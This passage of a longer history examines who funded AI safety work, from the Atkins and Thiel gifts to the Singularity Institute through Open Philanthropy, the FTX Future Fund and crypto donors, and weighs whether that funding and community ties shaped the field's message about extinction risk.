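It is hard to establish how much Brian and Sabine Atkins gave. ProPublica extracts figures from the institute's tax returns only from 2010 onwards. *SIAI* (Reinhart 2011) covers the returns for 2002 to 2009. Reinhart, a LessWrong reader, had no connection with the institute and had never given it money, but he already worried about existential risk and decided to donate at the end of his study.

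Reinhart found that the institute relied on a few large donors, though he had expected many small gifts from people enthusiastic about the future. The sums were tiny at first, and at the end of 2004 the institute had about $32,450. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants.

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, matched other people's gifts to the institute between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006, up to a total of $100,000. That limit was about three times what the institute had owned a year earlier. He joined its board of advisers that February, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A match encourages people to give before the deadline because each dollar they give brings in a second one, though this incentive is partly illusory if the patron would have given the money anyway.

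Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a short online profile, reports that Thiel provided $200,000 of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. The returns Reinhart read show only $125,000 from Thiel that year. Perhaps other donors did not give enough to use up the match, or Thiel paid part of it later. Robert Zahra gave almost as much, $123,000, and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

The institute's dependence on Thiel is easiest to measure for 2010. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell that $250,000 of the past year's income had come from him. By the notes that Open Philanthropy hosts, the institute's four full-time employees earned about $226,000 between them, so his gift would have paid all four. The tax return for 2010 shows total income of $914,898, of which $756,002 was donations and nearly all the rest came from the Singularity Summit. Thiel's share was therefore about

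of all income: $250,000 ÷ $914,898 = 27%

of donations: $250,000 ÷ $756,002 = 33%.

This calculation combines two sources, and the staff's "past year" may not have been the calendar year. The staff put total income at $500,000 to $700,000, which would make his share between 36% and 50%. Even on the lowest estimate, he provided more than a quarter of the institute's income. Its net assets at the end of 2010 would have covered about eight months of spending at that year's rate, so it could have operated for a while without his donations, but probably not without cuts.

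Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, became another important patron. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and the technology entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched donations to the institute up to $125,000. When Michael Vassar left the institute in 2012, he and Tallinn started MetaMed, a company that researched medical questions for wealthy clients, and Thiel invested $500,000.

Small donors mattered more for their number than for the sums they gave. MIRI counts thousands of donors since 2000, of whom only twelve have given $500,000 or more. Yudkowsky's fiction unexpectedly helped MIRI find larger donors. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had discovered MIRI through his Harry Potter story.

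### Software and cryptocurrency fortunes

The donors who began giving from 2014 onward were often far richer than earlier ones, and they could give large sums without asking a committee. In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who had created the payment network Ripple, gave MIRI about $500,000 in Ripple's currency. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million a year later.

Five of MIRI's twelve largest donors are cryptocurrency investors or developers. Two of them are McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The other three are anonymous, and one of them gave in 2026. Such donors can give very large sums when cryptocurrency prices are high, which makes an organisation's income hard to predict. ProPublica lists $7.6 million in contributions to MIRI for 2020 and $25.8 million for 2021, which was more than its total for 2010 to 2019. Contributions fell to $1.6 million in 2022.

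Buterin's gift to FLI in 2021 was much larger. The makers of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu had sent him half the supply without asking. He gave some of it to FLI, which valued the coins at about $665 million when it received them. Selling that many coins would drive down the price, so the gift was worth less in practice. It still transformed FLI's finances. Open Philanthropy's five general-support grants to FLI up to 2020 had totaled $726,000.

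Tallinn kept giving, and made his gifts more predictable by tying them to a formula. In 2020 he promised that each year for five years he would donate at least the value of 20,000 units of Ethereum's currency, at that year's lowest price. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he owed

20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million,

and he reported giving about $51 million. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several advisers how much good they expect each further dollar to do for each applicant. Software then combines their answers into a proposed set of grants. This spreads the judgement among several people, though Tallinn still provides most of the money.

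### Open Philanthropy and the growth of the field

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They planned to give away most of their fortune during their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy's staff investigated causes and recommended grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, usually provided the money.

This kind of support was new to FHI, which had relied on the Martin School, an insurer and small private gifts. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. According to Sandberg, the donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and generous, unrestricted funding let FHI expand in whatever way its staff thought would do the most good. The hiring freeze later kept FHI from spending much of the 2018 grant.

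Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had granted the field $330 million by 2023. They took the figure from Open Philanthropy, so it is more reliable than the dates they give. The money supported academic laboratories, conferences, fellowships and people who worked on their own. It also paid for online courses and programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

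Funders in an established field can look at a candidate's degree, publications and references from well-known professors. AI safety had few specialised courses or senior figures, so grant-makers often had to fund people without the usual credentials. This was probably unavoidable at the beginning, but it gave a good deal of power to the few people who decided which newcomers looked promising.

Open Philanthropy paid for policy work too. In January 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises officials on AI and other technologies. Its spending on policy grew rapidly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when governments began to ask for advice and few people were able to give it.

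In November 2025 Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It wanted to attract donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and began to offer funds for particular causes, including one for the risks of advanced AI. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, remained its largest source of money.

AI companies have also become a source of philanthropy. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit foundation that controls it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, and some of the money goes to AI safety, researchers who assess the danger from companies like Anthropic may increasingly rely on money made at those companies.

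### The Future Fund

For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy had a rival in the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism and had said he was earning money to give it away. Nick Beckstead, who had argued with Karnofsky about tiny probabilities in 2010 and later led the investigation of MIRI, left Open Philanthropy to run the fund.

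The Future Fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and by the end of June it had committed about $132 million. Only part of this was for AI. It moved quickly partly by giving other people budgets and letting them choose the grants. Applicants could get a decision within weeks, which appealed to researchers used to waiting months for one from universities.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw their money and FTX did not have it. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. A New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

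People still waiting for their grants had to find money elsewhere or abandon their plans. Those who had already received grants risked having to return them. American bankruptcy law sometimes lets the people winding up a failed company recover gifts it made during its last two years, even from a charity that knew nothing about the fraud. A small organisation that had spent its grant on salaries could therefore owe money it no longer had.

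Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to repay $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX-related sources in 2022. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, had received $6.5 million, and FTX's new managers went to court for records of the payments. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

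The loss also hurt researchers who had never applied to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy offered to consider applications from some of the fund's affected grantees, but it paused most new commitments in this area while it worked out how selective to be. It had set its standards assuming that another large donor would share the cost. With that donor gone, the same applicants were competing for much less money.

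### From charity to shares in AI companies

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, was the first AI company to announce that it meant to build general AI. Its founders needed an investor who would not dismiss the idea or ask when they would make a profit. Two of them, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, attended the Singularity Summit that year, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Yudkowsky's institute had thus given them access to a wealthy patron who already took the idea seriously, which most AI conferences did not. As Campos and Schiff note, Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. His firm put in about £1.4 million.

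Tallinn and Musk also invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Someone who fears a technology may still have reasons to invest in it, since an investor can talk to the people in charge and might take the place of another who cares only about profit. But the money also helps the company move faster, and an investor with a small share can be outvoted.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit alternative to Google's DeepMind. Its founding donors, including Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Amazon's cloud business, pledged a total of $1 billion. Campos and Schiff mistakenly write that Musk donated that amount himself, alongside other donors' gifts. OpenAI later said that it had received only about $130 million in donations, less than $45 million of it from Musk. Microsoft has been a very large investor in OpenAI but has never owned it outright, although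 Campos and Schiff call OpenAI a Microsoft subsidiary.

OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), its tax return for 2019, still describes its goal as helping humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By then OpenAI had set up a business whose investors could earn up to a hundred times their money, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile become one of OpenAI's largest donors. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that the main benefit would come from the partnership, which would give it a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

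Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these facts, which an outsider would have struggled to discover. The disclosure let readers give less weight to its judgement, but that judgement still wasn't independent, because the people it would normally have asked about an AI organisation were working for this one.

Campos and Schiff describe the later argument over whether the OpenAI grant did harm. Effective altruists judge a grant by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. If ten teams are already working on a problem and a donor pays Alice to join them, the grant may achieve little even if her results are excellent, because another team would soon have found the same thing. Defenders of the grant similarly argue that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or a little sooner, so the grant hardly affected the speed of AI development but did buy influence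 over safety. Critics reply that it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer.

OpenAI's own figures make the defence less comfortable. If its donations came to about $130 million, then Open Philanthropy supplied

$30 million ÷ $130 million = 23%

of them. Musk also stopped contributing in the middle of the grant period, when OpenAI had not yet found a commercial investor. On the other hand, Microsoft's investment in 2019 shows that OpenAI could attract far more money once it was willing to offer a return. The grant probably mattered for a year or two and much less after that.

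The influence it bought did not last long either. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (by then Karnofsky's wife) and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee who worked at the Georgetown centre it had funded, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the crisis had shown how fragile such voluntary arrangements were, and that the world should not depend on them.

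Tallinn had by then backed Anthropic as well. He led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, in April 2022, and FTX provided about $500 million of the $580 million raised. Anthropic presented itself as a company that put safety first, and most of its early money came from people who already believed that AI might be catastrophic.

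FTX had paid for its shares in Anthropic partly with customers' money. In 2024 the people winding up the exchange sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay those customers. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The table lists the main donations and pledges, but not investments.

| Donor | Recipient | Date | Sum | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | From 2000 | Not established | Create a Friendly AI |
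| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | December 2005 to February 2006 | Up to $100,000 | Match other donations |
| Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | December 2010 to January 2011 | Up to $125,000 | Match other donations |
| Elon Musk | FLI | January 2015 | $10 million | Research to keep AI beneficial |
| Musk, Altman, Thiel and others | OpenAI | December 2015 | $1 billion pledged, about $130 million received from all donors | Advance AI for the benefit of humanity |
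| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million | A role in safety and governance |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2018 | £13.3 million | Work on global catastrophic risks |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | January 2019 | $55 million | Advice to policymakers on new technology |
| Vitalik Buterin | FLI | 2021 | About $665 million in cryptocurrency, as valued on receipt | General support |
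| FTX Future Fund | Many people and organisations | February to June 2022 | About $132 million committed | Improve humanity's long-term prospects |

### Donors who turned away

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI says he had wanted control of it, or a merger with his car company Tesla, and withdrew when the other founders refused. Musk says OpenAI betrayed the charitable purpose he had funded. He kept talking about the danger, but in 2023 he started his own AI company, xAI.

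Moskovitz remained committed to AI safety but became more selective about whom he funded. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost its main source of funds. Moskovitz explained that he wanted to defend fewer areas because each one gave critics something else to attack. Lightcone had its own doubts about the community it served, and in 2023, as Campos and Schiff report, it closed one of its main programmes because it could no longer tell whether the work was reducing the risk from AI or helping people build it faster.

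Thiel's break was the most complete. Live Forever Club puts his total gifts to MIRI at more than $1.6 million, and MIRI still lists his foundation among its largest donors. But in later interviews he said that by about 2015 its members seemed to have lost interest in building anything and had turned from transhumanists into Luddites. He had donated because he thought a technological singularity was both important and desirable. He thought the greater danger was that progress would stop, or that a world government would use fear of technology to take control.

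His description of the change is partly accurate, because the institute went from planning to build a superintelligence to calling for a ban. But it had issued warnings before he began donating, so he almost certainly knew about them. He seems to have funded an organisation that promised to build a superintelligence and make it safe, and lost interest when it concluded that nobody yet knew how to make one safe.

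In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as someone who wants to stop all science and gave Yudkowsky as an example, according to newspapers that obtained recordings. He had made a more practical version of the complaint to Altman over dinner in November 2023, a few days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The journalist Keach Hagey reports that Thiel warned Altman how many people at the company had come to believe what Yudkowsky taught.

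## Did funders and community ties shape the message?

By the time Thiel complained to Altman about Yudkowsky's influence, many of the people who warned about AI had known their donors for years. Some critics conclude that the money shaped the message. In full, their argument has four premises:

1. Most of the money for the subject came from a few donors.
2. These donors already belonged to the same community as the people they funded, or that community won them over.
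3. Their grants influenced what researchers studied, whom organisations hired and which terms they used.
4. Without these donors, people would have described the risk differently.

A few like-minded donors dominated the field until about 2022. Some conclude that the usual account of AI risk reflects these donors' outlook more than the evidence, but it is much less clear how far the donors changed what anyone said.

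### How concentrated the money was

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, lists $763.6 million in grants between 2005 and June 2026. Open Philanthropy gave $176.8 million of this, or 23%, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's money, gave $144 million. But Open Philanthropy's yearly totals add up to $304.5 million, presumably because they include grants that the post does not list one by one. Using the larger figure also raises the field's total, to $891.3 million, and makes Open Philanthropy's share

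$304.5 million ÷ $891.3 million = 34%.

Nearly all the money came from philanthropists until 2023, when governments began to spend heavily. Britain's AI Security Institute alone accounts for about $159 million.

These figures are one person's count and leave out what AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Other estimates differ a good deal. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017, while the LessWrong post has Open Philanthropy alone giving $43.2 million that year. Most of that was the grant to OpenAI, but the remainder still seems to exceed the estimate for the whole field. One likely reason is that donors often announce in one year what grantees spend over several. Open Philanthropy published its grants, and an estimate for 2019 relied on its database. Donors who publish nothing are easy to miss, so such counts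 may exaggerate Open Philanthropy's share.

A donor's influence over an organisation depends more on how much of that organisation's budget it provides than on its share of the field's funding. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says organisations that Good Ventures supports often get 80% of their money from it, and calls this "an extreme degree of centralisation". Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that much of AI safety philanthropy comes from it and Good Ventures, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. Many of its main grantees want to get less than half their money from any one source.

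Most of the big private donors shared the community's outlook, but several had adopted it from the people they later funded rather than imposing it on them. Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded Tallinn, and talks with researchers had helped change Karnofsky's mind. Some early funders, including the insurer Amlin and the European Union, had no ties to the community. The governments that began funding the work in 2023 were also outsiders, although they hired some of their experts, such as Paul Christiano, from the community.

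### Selection, steering and amplification

Money can affect a field's message in three ways, which people often confuse.

| Effect | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Donors find people who already agree with them | Grantees held the same views before the grant |
| Steering | Grantees change their work to suit donors | Topics, wording or hiring change when money arrives or stops |
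| Amplification | More people hear the same claim | The audience grows while the claim stays the same |

Selection sounds harmless, because nobody has to say anything they don't believe. But it can still change what a field as a whole seems to think. Suppose 10 of 100 researchers consider extinction the main danger from AI, and a donor then pays for 30 new jobs and fills them all with people who agree. The share rises from 10% to

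40 ÷ 130 = 31%,

although nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the field before and after might think that new evidence had persuaded people.

There is plenty of evidence of selection by funders. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both published their main claims about superintelligence before they had a large donor. According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving, "the biggest funder in the space by far", usually finds its grants through its own research. This is a reasonable way to find good work, but it favours people already known to the staff or their acquaintances.

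Steering is harder to demonstrate because it requires knowing what people would otherwise have done. In one of the clearest cases, FHI's staff complained that outside funding, from academic grants and the insurer Amlin, had drawn them away from their main interests. If an insurer could do that, a donor that supplies 80% of a budget presumably could too.

Another test is whether funding came before the papers, as it should if money steers research. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds this pattern in work on AI governance, but the opposite in mechanistic interpretability. The post lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, while its keyword count of papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Grants that small can hardly have created the interest. But companies such as Anthropic paid for much of this research themselves, so the papers may have followed money that the post doesn't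 count.

The withdrawal of money can also put pressure on grantees. When Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work in 2024, organisations in those areas had to look elsewhere. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* estimates that they faced a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in one round of grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An organisation that could keep its main donor by dropping an unpopular project would have a strong reason to do so, even if nobody asked it to. This shows an incentive to conform, but not how many organisations did. At least one, MIRI, made its research secret in 2018 and believed that doing so had cost it donations.

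The best evidence that the message was amplified is that one of its claims hardly changed while its audience grew. Bostrom called the prevention of existential risk a "global priority" in the title of his 2013 paper. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from FTX, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The heads of the leading AI companies signed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning to the European Parliament, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount in a critical review of the literature on AI and existential risk.

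Donors had also paid to put people where officials would listen to them. Ahmed and her colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the community's members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that they will keep influencing the debate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The public was much less convinced. The Inquirer cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships.

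### Experts, extinction and the AI companies

Critics object in particular to how the message treats AI risk as a technical problem for experts, puts extinction before the harm that AI does today, and favours working inside AI companies over campaigning against them. Donors seem to have influenced some of these features more than others.

Campos and Schiff contrast the technical approach with the movements against climate change and cruelty to animals, which presented their causes early on as social problems. Someone who worries about farm animals can stop eating meat or join a protest, but someone who hears that the solution lies in advanced computer science may see no way to help. Campos and Schiff think this helps explain why AI safety continued to be led by an elite. They attribute the technical approach partly to the movement's origins among intellectuals and partly to effective altruists'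 fondness for technological solutions.

The technical approach came before the big donors. Yudkowsky was already treating Friendliness as a design problem in 2001, when the institute had very little money. Later funders may have helped preserve this emphasis. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) criticises grant programmes for mainly supporting technical safety research, especially on alignment, at the expense of research on people. Its examples are one programme run by OpenAI and another by Britain's AI Security Institute, so the preference extends beyond the early philanthropists.

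Philanthropists also began to pay for work on laws and institutions. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023, so governance received 43% of that year's combined total. Donors no longer treated AI risk as a problem only for computer scientists, though think tank reports on topics such as export controls are hardly more accessible to the public than technical papers on topics such as corrigibility.

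The vocabulary is also hard to credit to donors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says effective altruism heavily influenced the field. It connects the "negative side effects" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips. The connection is plausible, but the example of a side effect in "Concrete Problems" is a cleaning robot breaking a vase, which anyone selling such robots would also want to prevent.

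Putting extinction first follows from Bostrom's argument about the number of future lives, which he had made before Open Philanthropy existed. Donors then paid people to develop that argument, but they did not always prefer the most alarming version. The grant programme Musk funded in 2015 probably made the message less dramatic, because the programme had to appeal to academics who did not share FLI's fears.

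Research on AI safety is also much broader than the argument about extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight groups. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred road sign that a program might misread. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the problem of corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or shut it down). Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that talk of extinction drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenario resist safety measures in general.

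The review's method partly explains its result. Its search terms included "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which brought in a lot of ordinary engineering. It also left out LessWrong and most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The review therefore shows that many safety researchers work on problems other than extinction, but it provides little evidence about what the community's donors chose to fund.

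*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should include every effort to prevent harm from AI, and that people should judge each effort on its merits. On that view, a program that unfairly rejects loan applicants is also a safety problem. A donor could still put extinction first, but would have to defend that choice each time rather than treat it as part of the definition of safety.

The influence of money and friendship is most plausible in relations with AI companies. Campos and Schiff compare the situation to environmental campaigners being close friends with oil executives, and warn that such ties may discourage organisations from funding anything the companies would find too hostile. Open Philanthropy bought a role in OpenAI's governance while Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, and Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. A public campaign to shut these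 companies down would have been awkward for all these funders.

There are also good practical reasons to work with AI companies. They have the most advanced systems, so researchers need their cooperation to test them. But Campos and Schiff point out that a movement can negotiate and apply pressure at the same time. Henry Spira, an American animal rights campaigner, threatened companies such as Revlon with hostile advertising and demonstrations while talking regularly to their employees. Radical campaigners can make a company more willing to deal with moderate ones, although they sometimes discredit the whole cause. AI safety had hardly any radical campaigners before 2023.

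When organisations began to call for a halt, two of the most prominent had money of their own. FLI had Buterin's gift when it asked for a six-month pause, and MIRI had savings from the cryptocurrency boom of 2021. This may have made them more willing to speak out, since it is easier to attack a company when your main donor is not one of its shareholders. The evidence is only suggestive, because their leaders were already among the people most worried about AI. By April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, AI safety advocates were making social media videos to reach the public directly.

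### A near-monoculture?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, wrote in the journal *Science* that AI safety was a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff cite this criticism and think the rationalist community is partly responsible for the monoculture. They describe that community as open to inconvenient truths, strict about how people should argue, and inclined to settle moral questions by calculation. They add that only a minority of the people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, so the concepts used there might not fit the systems engineers build.

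*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a related complaint from many AI ethics researchers, who say that people working on alignment are mostly highly educated white men from fairly wealthy, secular backgrounds. Such a group may claim to speak for humanity while overlooking problems its members never face. Someone who has never had trouble with the police, for instance, may be slow to notice how a faulty face-recognition system can harm an innocent person. The group's makeup affects which objections its members are likely to raise, though it doesn't make their other conclusions wrong.

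Lazar also tried to broaden the field. In November 2023 he helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. For example, a diagnostic program might pass every laboratory test and still harm patients if tired doctors stopped questioning it.

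Some researchers reject the charge of monoculture. A contributor to *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, started working on the subject before reading *Superintelligence* and despite disliking MIRI's approach. That is only one person's experience, and Campos and Schiff's own history contains better evidence that the field is not intellectually uniform. In it, Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky led a group that was less pessimistic than MIRI and expected more gradual progress. Many people with this outlook hope to use advanced language models to automate safety research, while MIRI wants to stop companies from building such models.

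The debate can still be socially narrow. Most of the people in it have read the same books, and several have lived in the same houses. They are also isolated, partly because outsiders wanted little to do with them. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the community as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". While universities kept their distance, students who wanted to work on the problem had few places to go except organisations the community's donors supported.

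### Extinction as advertising

AI companies are also accused of promoting the fear of extinction for their own benefit. A product that might destroy the world sounds extremely powerful, which may attract investors. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch adds in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the fear distracts people from present harm. Tobacco companies used to say that nobody had enough evidence to regulate cigarettes, and the group argues that AI executives have found a new method, which is to talk about future threats instead.

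Fear of AI might also help the companies get favourable rules. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the industry it is supposed to control. If a licence costs $10 million, for example, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay but a start-up with five employees cannot, so a rule meant to protect the public also protects the large company from competition. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful AI systems, and critics suspected him of seeking this kind of protection.

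The fear is too old to have started as corporate PR. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the "corporate PR stunt" theory is "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of a "catastrophe" in which machines dominate people. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who had no AI product to sell, predicted in 1993 that humans might go extinct.

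Some executives also held these opinions before they had an AI company to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2011, a decade before he co-founded Anthropic, though he then thought it might not be real.

The heads of most of the largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have usually dismissed or played down the risk of extinction. More of them would presumably warn of it if fear were good advertising. Altman spoke of it less after OpenAI became successful, which could mean the warnings had never helped him or that he no longer needed them.

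The companies' response to actual legislation also fits the theory poorly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and made the developers liable for some of the harm. The Center for AI Safety had helped draft the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Anthropic cautiously supported it after asking for amendments, and the governor vetoed it. This does not rule out capture, since a company may oppose one law because it hopes to have more influence over another. But it shows that people who warn about extinction and companies that sell AI often want different things from governments.

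Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote stories about human-level AI to raise their own value. Their review of 81 papers found many bold and poorly supported claims about existential risk, and very little about the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. This is a useful criticism of the papers, but the review could not test the companies' motives because it covered academic articles, not company documents. Bareis and colleagues also credit the ties between Thiel, the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with bringing existential risk into the centre of American policy, although Thiel and Andreessen have spent years attacking the people who warn about it.

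The accusation returned in September 2026, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Many people called his post a blunder or "fear marketing". Axios replied that influential figures had said similar things for years. One of them is the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google in 2023 over the risks and puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, which seems unlikely to help sell shares. But a company can believe a warning and still profit from it, and outsiders can seldom tell how much each motive matters.

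### Where a belief comes from

Even if all four premises of the funding argument were true, its conclusion would not follow. A smoke alarm salesman may tell you that the wiring in your house is dangerous because he wants to make a sale, but his motive doesn't affect whether the wiring is dangerous. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief merely because of where it came from.

The salesman's motive does matter if you have to take his word for it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a warning is true. An independent expert would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. When the expert endorses it, the chance that it is true rises to

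(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

Now suppose a donor chose the expert because the expert already endorsed the warning. You would have heard the endorsement whether or not the warning was true, so it isn't evidence, and the chance stays at 10%. The same is true if the donor chose ten experts this way. Learning that a donor picked them is a reason to disregard their agreement, but it doesn't lower the chance below 10%.

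Readers can assess much of the case for AI risk without trusting the people who made it or knowing who paid for the research. They can check the calculation about the shutdown button, or ask, as Hanson did, whether each improvement to a machine is harder than the last. Who makes a judgement matters much more when outsiders cannot check it, as with Hubinger's 10% estimate or a donor's belief that one AI company is more responsible than its rivals.

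Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its judgement. Its 2023 competition attracted 135 entries, and it gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The institute had run a tournament in which forecasters with good records rated the danger from AI much lower than AI specialists did. Schukraft, who organised the competition, later wrote that the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy was, but had not changed its views much. A donor that only wanted agreement would not have paid for these entries. But Open Philanthropy's own staff were among the judges, and it alone decided whether the objections should affect its grants.

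Outsiders need to be able to check some of the work themselves. Navaie proposes that safety researchers publish their materials and disclose what happened when other people tried to break their results, so that even a close-knit community would have to make claims that strangers can test. This would help with experiments on AI systems, but less with the decision to trust a particular company, which depends on private conversations and on guesses about how its leaders will behave under pressure. Donors who own shares in the company or are friends with its founders are badly placed to make that decision for everyone else.

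## How outsiders received the warnings

AI researchers were the outsiders best placed to judge the warnings, but for years few of them commented. Scientists in other fields mostly kept their distance too. Even Martin Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe".

### From Asilomar to the extinction statement

AI researchers first responded collectively in 2009. The year before, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, had set up a panel of about two dozen researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. One group discussed the fear that people would lose control of AI, another discussed nearer-term disruption, and a third discussed legal and ethical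 questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system injures someone.

In its interim report that August, the panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. It wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems, and it suggested telling the public that these outcomes were unlikely. The *New York Times* had covered the meeting in July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", nearly the opposite of the panel's conclusion.

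The panel summarised its discussions in a few pages and gave few reasons for its views. It did not go through Good's or Yudkowsky's argument step by step, so readers could not tell whether the panel had found a mistake in either.

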